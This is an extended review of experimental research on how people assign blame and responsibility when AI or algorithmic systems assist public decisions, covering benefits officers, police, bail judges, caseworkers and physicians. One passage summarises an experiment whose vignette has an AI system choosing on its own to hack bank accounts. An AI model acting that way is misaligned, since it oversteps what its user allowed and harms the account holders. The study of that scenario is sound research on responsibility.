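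Part of that difference is reasonable, because an organisation that builds its own system has more control over how it works. But an agency that buys a system still decides how its staff use it. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could create gaps in accountability. An agency that wanted less blame might achieve more by changing who supplies the system than by calling it something else.

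In an experiment reported in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Here, by contrast, participants blamed government authorities less when AI had made the error, or had only assisted with the decision, than when a human had made the error. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame.

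| Experiment | Country | Bad decision | Whom respondents judged | Effect of using AI or an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | United States | Probation, then a fatal accident | The judge | No reduction in blame |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Netherlands | Discrimination in a public service | The public organisation | No reduction in responsibility |
| Tao and colleagues | China | Administrative error | Government authorities | Less blame |

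The type of mistake could explain part of the conflict. People may see a machine's administrative error as an unintended technical fault, but expect a public body to check an algorithm for discrimination before using it. Research on companies weakens this explanation. According to *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, people are less outraged when a company discriminates through an algorithm than through human decisions, probably because they see less prejudice behind it, and they are also less likely to find the company legally liable. Perhaps people expect more of public bodies than of companies. Outrage also differs from responsibility, since someone can accept that nobody at an agency meant harm and still hold the agency fully responsible.

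The results may also depend on who is being blamed. The judge made the final decision in every version of the American story, so respondents always had an obvious person to blame. "Government authorities" are further from any single error. An official's mistake may reflect on the authority that hired and supervised her, while software may seem to come from outside the authority. The Dutch result about outside developers fits this explanation. If the Chinese respondents imagined that a company had supplied the AI, they may have shifted some of the blame to the company. But the Dutch participants were also judging an organisation, and on average they didn't excuse it, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

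The effect of country is harder to interpret. Greater confidence in government AI could lead Chinese respondents to blame the authorities less for AI errors than for human errors, if they thought the authorities had acted sensibly in relying on AI. They may also be reluctant to criticise the authorities in a survey, but that would not by itself create a gap, because it would lower the blame for both kinds of error.

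The three experiments differ in the mistake, the country and whom participants were asked about, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to use the same story in several countries and ask about the official, the agency and the vendor each time. For now, Dutch and American agencies have little reason to expect an algorithm to deflect blame, while Chinese agencies have some reason to expect it.

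### Separate ratings and divided shares

Respondents in the American study blamed the algorithm when the judge followed its bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found that people blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for bail decisions. Whether blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on people depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

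Suppose a survey asks people to rate how much they blame the officer, the agency and the system, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so people can blame the system more without blaming the officer less. If the survey instead asks people to divide 100 points of blame among the three, every point given to the system has to come from the officer or the agency. The table uses invented ratings to show the same opinions in both forms.

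| | Rating without AI | Rating with AI | Share without AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 80 | 80 | 57% | 40% |
| Agency | 60 | 60 | 43% | 30% |
| AI system | – | 60 | – | 30% |
| Total | 140 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The officer's share of the blame falls from 57% to 40% even though people blame her exactly as much as before. If a survey reported only shares, the system would seem to have protected her. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment also divided a fixed total, 100 points of accountability, so their answers cannot show whether they felt less accountable in absolute terms.

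When participants rate each party's blame on a separate scale, they can blame one more without blaming the other less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used separate scales in a series of experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack accounts, they blamed the user less (50) and the AI more (74). Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference to the ratings.

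The stories changed what the AI was free to do, which had a much larger effect than any label covered so far. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that an AI's real authority deserves more attention than its name. If the same holds for government, people would blame the benefits officer less when the system chose which payments to stop than when it carried out her instructions, whatever the agency called the system. But hacking is a crime, and few people would judge it exactly as they would a mistakenly stopped payment.

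Measuring blame in shares is still useful when a real institution has to divide it. An American jury in an injury case may have to assign percentages of fault, which affect how much each defendant pays and how much the victim receives. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors who blame it must assign its share elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that share goes.

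They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms such as a deleted set of business files. The parties were the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors happened to start with identical percentages in a case about a leaked manuscript:

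| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

When the AI could no longer bear fault but nothing else about the case had changed, the first juror gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. The second increased everyone else's share roughly in proportion. The third lowered the company's share and assigned more blame to the victim and the user.

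About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 sets of answers in which jurors blamed the AI, at least part of its share later went to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95 sets, the victim or user received more blame than a proportional increase would have given them. Some of these jurors may have had good reasons, because in two of the four stories Nguyen and colleagues wrote, the deployer had not helped cause the harm.

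A benefits agency resembles the deployer, the officer resembles the user and the claimant is the victim. If the claimant wins her payment back through public law, nobody has to divide fault into percentages. But a manager who first blamed "the system" and then had to name a person might well blame the officer, or blame the claimant for not following up with her employer.

### People who work beside an AI system

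Much of the evidence that people blame a human more when an AI is involved comes from studies that ask participants to divide responsibility between two parties. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments about bank lending, with 1,801 participants in total. In each story, an employee processed loans in a team with either an AI system or another employee. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying customers' financial details, and nothing suggested which of them had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100.

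On average, participants placed the slider 7 to 14 points further towards the human employee when the teammate was an AI system. The paper gives the largest difference as 14 points in one place and 13 in another. The result held for both serious and minor mistakes, and regardless of whether participants imagined themselves or someone else as the employee.

In the first experiment, participants imagined being the employee. They took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI system (48 points) than when it was a colleague (41 points), but still assigned slightly more than half of the total to the AI.

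The researchers think the cause is perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, which makes the human look like the one who had a choice. In the second experiment, people held the human about 12 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, and perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of those points. How much of a mind people saw in the teammate did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that AI threatened their own worth. Carro and Lagnado's experiments support the explanation because they varied the AI's freedom directly and blame changed as expected.

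The lending experiments are weaker evidence for it. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, on similar sliders, so their first answers may have influenced their later ones. The researchers also did not preregister the studies.

Another problem is that a slider with a team member at each end measures only how people divide the blame. Suppose that, in separate ratings, people would give the employee 60 in either team, a human colleague 58 and an AI system 32. The employee's share would be 51% beside the colleague and 65% beside the AI, which is close to what the second experiment found. People might therefore blame the employee equally in both teams, but blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague. This would also fit the American study of judges, where the algorithm made little difference to the judge's own rating.

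*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Participants rated responsibility when a person had followed advice to act selfishly, using a single scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser and less for that person. The average was 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI. When people rejected advice to act generously, whether it came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference. An officer who follows a system's recommendation is more like these advisees than like an equal member of a team, so the smaller effect may be a better guide to her case.

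The lending stories always described the AI as part of a team and never as a tool, so they don't show how the word "partner" affects blame. The results do suggest that the public would not excuse an officer merely because her agency had paired her with an AI "colleague". She might be blamed more than an officer who shared the file with another person.

### AI systems that people regard as tools

The case for "tool" depended on the assumption that the word would direct responsibility towards people. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people can regard something as a tool and still hold it partly responsible. They gave 746 people a story about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the driver and the AI separately on 200-point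 scales.

After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the AI had been active than when it had been inactive, and rated the AI 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. When the driver avoided the crash, the active AI's rating rose by 137 points, to about the same level as the driver's. People gave the AI more credit for a good result than blame for a bad one. In all of these conditions, people strongly agreed that the AI was a tool. Whether the AI warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel made no difference.

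Longin and colleagues then told 194 other people about the same crash but described the device as an ordinary warning device without AI. These participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. Describing the device as AI therefore seems to have mattered, although this compares two separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups.

It is less clear that AI relieved the driver of responsibility in a way an ordinary device would not. In the main statistical model, the ordinary device had no reliable effect on the driver's rating. But the simple difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 29, so people may excuse a driver a little whenever a device gives a warning.

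This is a problem for an agency that hopes to keep responsibility with its staff by calling the system a tool. People already thought of the car's system as a tool and still assigned responsibility to it. Their beliefs about blame may matter more. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people for *Blaming Humans and Machines* and found that blame for an AI system depended mainly on whether a person thought blaming machines made sense. Those who thought it did blamed the machine as much as anyone else, but people generally blamed its developers and users heavily too.

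Simple explanations of the AI's decisions did not affect blame unless they revealed obvious discrimination, for instance by race or gender. People then blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. An agency would therefore not escape blame by giving claimants its reasons, and if those reasons exposed a fault, attention would turn to the people who could correct it.

### Human-like wording

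*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions more directly. Participants read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text on recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other called them algorithms that companies use to make predictions. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

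Among the 718 people who read these texts, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of wording for any of the three rankings. This result is more reassuring than that of Petersen and Almor's much smaller study of grammar, which tentatively suggested that making the AI the actor in a sentence might protect the company behind it from blame.

However, the rankings may be too crude to show some changes in opinion. Someone could come to blame the developer much less and still rank the developer first. To check whether reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another 97 people an alarming text about the dangers of AI. It clearly changed opinions about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but the evidence again favoured no change in how participants ranked users and developers. Either people have fairly firm views about responsibility, or this measure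 would have missed most effects of a single reading. Participants also read general articles, whereas a claimant would read a letter about her own money.

### Delegation that citizens cannot check or challenge

Citizens may care less about what an agency calls a system than about whether anyone can correct it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested reactions to three problems that arise when governments delegate tasks to AI. People may be unable to assess how the system makes decisions, the government may be unable to manage without it, and there may be no effective way to contest its decisions.

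The analysis covered the answers of 1,198 people in the UK, who each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it more efficiently. Three further versions described the same benefits of AI but added a paragraph about one of the problems. The experiment measured trust in government, feelings of lost control and support for AI, but not blame.

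Reading about efficient AI raised people's trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised their sense of losing control from 4.1 to about 4.5. When the text included a paragraph about any of the three problems, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

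So most of the increase in lost control came from the warning, not from the mention of AI. The three problems had very similar effects, so it is hard to say which one an agency should fix first. People may also have reacted to the general tone of the warnings. But in an earlier test with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions were hard to contest were less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state, so they had apparently understood the specific problem.

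This suggests that the benefits agency could do more for a claimant's confidence by sending a letter that explains how to dispute the suspension and which person will review it than by replacing "digital colleague" with "tool". Wuttke and colleagues did not test such a letter. They also had no version in which human officials made decisions that were equally hard to challenge, so people may have been objecting to unaccountable government as much as to AI.

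## Experiments with decision-makers who receive machine advice

Unlike people who read a story about a bad decision, the benefits officer has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. She has a recommendation on her screen and an unopened letter in the file. Researchers have put several thousand people, including police officers and civil servants, in roughly her position. The researchers usually varied who gave the advice or what it recommended, and kept the description of the system the same.

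### The same score from an algorithm or an expert

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat build on three experiments they had already run in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school's board and had to choose which of three teachers' temporary contracts to end. Each teacher had a score predicting future performance, but other evidence contradicted the scores. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human experts had.

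The three experiments found no sign that people ignore the contrary evidence more often when the score comes from an algorithm, as they would if they deferred to machines in particular. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

Since only the stated source of the scores changed, this is in effect a test of a description. The gap between "algorithm" and "expert" is wider than the gap between "tool" and "digital colleague". If the wider gap made no detectable difference to how often people followed a score, an agency has little reason to expect much from the narrower one. (Offices where staff already think of AI systems as colleagues could be an exception, as the companies with AI agents on their charts may have been.)

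However, a comparison with experts cannot show that people used the algorithm well. Suppose 60 out of 100 people drop the lowest-scoring teacher when an algorithm gives the score, and 60 out of 100 do so when experts give it. The experiment would find no automation bias. But if only 35 would have dropped that teacher after reading the other evidence alone, each kind of score changed 25 decisions, and people relied too much on both. The experiment would need a group with no scores to detect this. The result is therefore fairly reassuring for an agency that replaces an expert's score with a machine's, but not for one that gives officers a score for the first time.

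The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes. Participants were more inclined to follow a score that fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, and they did this as much with the experts' scores as with the algorithm's.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That seems likely, but the alertness may not last. Participants who had just read about the scandal may also have guessed the purpose of a survey on algorithms and ethnic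 minorities. And as the scandal showed, officials don't always behave at work as they do in surveys.

### Advice that matches an official's own judgement

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen looked at professional experience instead of stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch police officers short accounts of a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose one of two places from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

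The system sometimes recommended the place that police experience favoured and sometimes the other place. For cash-machine robbers, for instance, experience favoured the place near the motorway, because they almost always escape that way in fast cars. Officers' trust in the recommendation was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it matched experience, and officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought, and do not trust AI blindly.

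The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a 0.4-point difference goes with only about 10% higher odds. For example, an officer's chance of following the advice would rise from 60% to about 62%. Recommendations that went against experience still received an average trust rating of 4.9 out of 7.

The experiment also cannot show whether officers were wrong to follow the system, because neither place was the correct answer. An officer who followed matching advice might have gone to the same place anyway. The choices of officers who received no recommendation could have shown whether this was so, but Selten and colleagues left that group out of the analysis because it was not needed to test any of their hypotheses.

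Even so, the study is a warning about relying on review to catch errors. If the benefits officer already suspects that claimants often hide earnings, "recommend: suspend payment" will probably seem right to her whatever her agency calls the system. She may miss mistakes she would have made herself more often than ones that surprise her.

### Professionals who oversee a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that analysed a group deciding without AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

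The applicants were real people, 528 Italians and Germans who months earlier had spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. The human resources professionals earned more if the applicant they hired had completed more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had paid more back.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI. The second saw grades from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the second and third groups which system they had, and warned the second group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

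Professionals were equally likely to follow the two systems, but followed neither very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. It doesn't mention how little they followed either one, although Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use machine advice, rather than automation bias.

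This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. An agency's officers could therefore override a system frequently and still make more biased decisions because of it, which a count of overrides would not reveal.

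Each professional's own preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as without one. The systems did not make people more prejudiced, but a fair system did not stop people from acting on their prejudices.

In this experiment, the warning bears most directly on descriptions. The researchers described the generic system honestly, including its main fault, and professionals relied on it no less than on the fair one. But nobody saw the generic system's grades without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect. The professionals also had a reason to ignore it, because their pay depended on picking good performers and the generic system predicted performance slightly better. A benefits officer with a daily target could face a similar conflict if her agency warned her about a system that saved her time.

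Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why they didn't do more. They saw themselves as representing their employer's view and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the system could, but rarely found out how their decisions turned out. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

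Thirteen volunteers may not be typical, but their complaints are easy to act on. An agency could tell its officers that an unread document from an employer is always a reason to delay a suspension, and could send them the results of appeals against their decisions. Either would probably help the benefits officer more than the sentence "AI assists, you decide".

### Advisers who can take the blame

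The professionals in these interviews were loyal to their employers, but an official may also want to protect herself. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether managers keep bad advice when they can blame the adviser for it.

The 143 managers, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, imagined running a business that made walking frames and had to forecast next year's sales. Each received a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system. The forecasts were identical, and the researchers deliberately made them poor by using a method that doesn't suit growing sales. Managers could see five years of past forecasts beside the actual sales, and could adjust the new forecast as they liked.

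A manager whose final forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. In half of the experiment's conditions, a manager who left the adviser's forecast unchanged was exempt, however wrong it turned out to be. Aschauer and colleagues call the adviser in those conditions "blamable".

| Adviser | Exemption for leaving the forecast unchanged | Average adjustment | Average final error |
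|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Human expert | Yes | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| AI system | No | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| AI system | Yes | 6.0% | 17.0% |

Without the exemption, managers adjusted the expert's and the AI system's forecasts by about the same amount. With it, they adjusted the expert's forecasts much less and made slightly worse forecasts themselves, but they did not adjust the AI system's forecasts any less. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expected their superiors to accept a human expert as a scapegoat more readily than a machine.

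This is mildly good news for the benefits office, where the rules may also make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject one. But the evidence is weak. The difference between the two advisers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers had a human expert who could be blamed. Excluding managers who failed questions about the instructions also reduced the sample from 225 to 143, of whom 56 had the exemption and 87 did not. If the groups began at similar sizes, the more complicated instructions for the exemption probably led to more exclusions, and the remaining managers may not have been comparable.

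The managers with the exemption felt less responsible for the final forecast whether the adviser was human or an AI system, but they kept correcting the AI system's forecast. Felt responsibility is therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of checking, since an officer could tell her agency that the system shares the responsibility and still read every file.

Among managers who could blame their AI adviser, those who rated it as more socially competent adjusted its forecast by 4.5% on average, while those who rated it lower adjusted it by 6.9%. Aschauer and colleagues speculate that a system that talks might make a better scapegoat than one that shows numbers on a screen. If so, people might correct a "partner" or "digital colleague" with a name and a voice less than they would correct a plain tool.

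That goes well beyond the data, though. All of the managers read a similar description of the AI system, and the ratings came from a questionnaire about how comfortable people feel with robots, so the ratings probably reflect the manager more than the system. The groups were tiny, and the result again fell short of statistical significance. A better test would randomly assign managers to read either a more sociable or a less sociable description of the same system.

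Nobody has yet shown how far public officials behave like these managers. *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI* (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland, for which the researchers were still collecting data. One tests whether officials prefer to hand a decision to AI when the decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash. The researchers expect this because an opaque system lets officials attribute the decision to something other than themselves.

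### Language-model assistants

The systems in these experiments produced scores, grades, forecasts or places on a map. Many officials now use language models, which can write a whole answer. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that frontline public workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for using it. They mostly use ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and individual workers have usually adopted these systems without waiting for their employer.

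Many officials may therefore be using systems that their agency has never described to them, leaving them with only the vendor's description. A name like "Copilot" suggests something closer to a partner than a tool.

The best evidence on how such systems affect benefits work comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, described by Nava, a company that builds digital services for American public agencies. In the trial, 125 caseworkers answered difficult questions of the kind that clients ask about benefits. The caseworkers came from non-profit organisations that help people claim, so they could advise clients but not approve or stop payments. Some answered alone, while others saw suggestions from a chatbot. The researchers controlled how often the suggestions were right.

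Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. The caseworkers would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, so they must have rejected or overlooked many correct ones. Relying too little on the best chatbots lowered their accuracy in this trial, and such errors could lose clients money.

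Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average gain of 40%. If this is relative to the caseworkers' unaided accuracy, the gain is about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest in the hardest scenarios. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations could use a chatbot in their real work, but they tended to use it less over time. A trial that puts a suggestion beside every question may therefore overstate how much a chatbot helps in an office where people have to remember to open it.

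In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions both unaided and with a language model, producing 736 pairs of answers. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians took the model's advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, but they also gave up a correct answer about 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

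So the same person can rely on an assistant both too little and too much. A name that makes officers more suspicious could prevent some errors of commission but also cause them to reject more correct advice, and an agency would have to measure both effects to tell whether the name had helped. Neither study varied what the assistant was called, but the quality of the chatbot's suggestions mattered a great deal in Los Angeles, so an agency will probably gain more by improving the answers than by renaming the system.

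### Requiring people to justify their decisions

People tend to check more carefully when they expect someone to judge their work, so an agency could tell officers before they decide that they must justify their decisions. If the benefits officer learns about this duty only after she has signed, she can do little except defend what she did.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up to their Dutch experiments to test this remedy on algorithmic advice. They repeated the earlier design but told some randomly chosen participants in advance that they would be accountable for the decision. They expected this to weaken selective adherence. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results, so although the remedy has good general support, there is little direct evidence that it works for officials who use algorithms.

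A duty to justify can also backfire if it applies to only one choice. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters who had to explain their adjustments in writing made fewer and smaller ones. In another study they cite, people who expected to justify their decisions preferred to leave travel arrangements to automated software. If decision-makers must give written reasons only for rejecting the machine's advice, they will probably accept it more often, without necessarily thinking about it more.

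The agency could ask her to give reasons for a random sample of her decisions, whichever way she had decided. She would then have as much reason to open the employer's letter before suspending a payment as before continuing it. The time this took would depend on the size of the sample. If she handled eighty claims a day and spent ten minutes explaining one in every twenty, the explanations would take forty minutes a day.

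### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

An agency could also hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own decision. She would then have to look at the file to decide, and the agency would have the baseline of unaided decisions it needs to measure automation bias.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice does not fully protect people from bad advice. The physicians gave up about a third of their own correct answers when the model was wrong, and some of the pathologists in the experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues report did the same. Experts who saw the advice straight away might have done even worse, but these studies did not include such a group, so they do not show how much committing first helps.

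Deciding before seeing the machine's advice may also reduce accuracy. The Dutch police officers trusted advice less when it contradicted their experience, and the Los Angeles caseworkers did not follow many correct suggestions. Someone who has already written down an answer may defend it more stubbornly than someone who has only a vague impression. An officer who decides first could therefore make fewer errors of commission but also learn less from a system that is usually right.

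The more certain drawback is the time the procedure takes. If a first judgement took three minutes, eighty claims would take four hours, and an officer who now spends forty seconds on each claim doesn't have that time. The agency could use the procedure only for recommendations that would stop someone's income, or for a random sample of claims each month. Sampling wouldn't directly protect claimants outside the sample, but the agency would learn how often its officers changed right decisions to wrong ones.

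### Explanations and citations

Selten and colleagues also found that explaining recommendations had no reliable effect on officers' trust, although officers noticed the extra detail. Half of the recommendations came without reasons, and the others had a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often escape by the motorway. The study could have missed a small effect, but that would not be much help to agencies, which often hope that explanations will lead officers to use advice more sensibly.

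In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system with explanations in text, pictures or both. The combination increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not lead to better decisions. None of the formats helped people judge when to trust the system.

Citations had a stronger effect on the physicians, in both directions:

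| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and took correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the answer was correct, though a wrong answer could equally have one. The comparison is between answers with and without citations, so the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Still, the drop from 92% to 35% is large enough to worry any agency whose assistant cites the regulations after every sentence. An officer who sees "section 12(3)" beside a recommendation might assume that someone has checked that the section applies.

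*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) defines appropriate reliance in police work as neither stubbornly rejecting AI recommendations nor complacently accepting them. An explanation that only makes a system more persuasive cannot achieve this, because it also makes the system's wrong recommendations more persuasive.

Choosing which analysis to show people may work better than showing them more of it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI model and written analysis from a language model. In one version, an algorithm adapted which analysis participants saw. Participants in that version almost always had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The experiment also included people who worked unaided, as a baseline.

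These were prediction tasks with known answers, which the algorithm needs to learn what helps. A benefits agency might have such answers for mismatched earnings but not for whether someone made reasonable efforts to find work. It could start with something simpler and test it on old files. Instead of a reason for the suspension, the screen could show the two earnings figures side by side, with a note that a letter from the employer is unopened.

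## Court records before and after scores became recommendations

Kentucky judges already heard a risk level for each defendant when deciding bail, and in 2011 a new law added a recommendation. The state did not rename its system, so the court records cannot be used to measure the effect of changing what a system is called. They are, however, the closest real-world test of what happens when a system that gave officials information starts to give them recommendations as well.

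### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A judge who sets bail decides the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. In Kentucky, a court employee phoned the judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The judge mainly chose whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to be released. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013 and counts a decision as lenient if the judge did not require money.

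The risk score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a past misdemeanour conviction added 2. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the number of points. The score was meant to predict whether a released defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest, and researchers call either outcome misconduct.

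From 8 June 2011, the law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the court employee a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been lenient in only 32%. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, not all scores below 14. The legislature could have used either cut-off with the same scores, so its choice was a policy decision about how many people to release.

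### The effect of the recommendation

After the law took effect, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. High-risk cases, which had no recommendation, showed no similar rise. If something general such as crowded jails had made judges more lenient, it should have affected those cases too. The same law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

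High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared people with nearly identical scores. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the person with 13. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges were lenient with defendants just below each cutoff between risk levels than with those just above it.

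| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Line between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Before the law, judges were already more lenient just below the line between moderate and high risk, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer defendants below the line had felony convictions. The recommendation would explain why this gap in leniency then grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases with a score of 14, and 6.2 points is about 40% of that rate.

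However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups received the same recommendation, so a gap in how judges treated them reflects the level alone. Before the law, this gap was 80% as large as it was afterwards (7.9 against 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

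New use of the levels in the other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, a 30 to 40% increase in the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases.

This range understates the uncertainty because it is calculated as if the estimates from before the law were exact. Those estimates come from less than three months of records, since the state had changed the checklist in March 2011. Even so, an effect of zero seems unlikely. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can see that such a person is low risk without being given a risk level, but lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

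### A cost model of following advice

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release.

A simplified example shows how this could change decisions. Suppose a judge releases a defendant when

risk of misconduct × personal cost of a bad outcome < cost of detention

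Suppose a judge gives a weight of 4 to a bad outcome, which brings headlines and perhaps a lost election, and a weight of 1 to detaining someone. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 1/4, or 25%. If a recommendation to release removes 30% of the blame, the weight of a bad outcome falls from 4 to 2.8, and the cut-off rises to 1/2.8, or about 36%. A defendant with a 30% risk would have stayed in jail before the law but is released after it, even though the judge has the same information about him.

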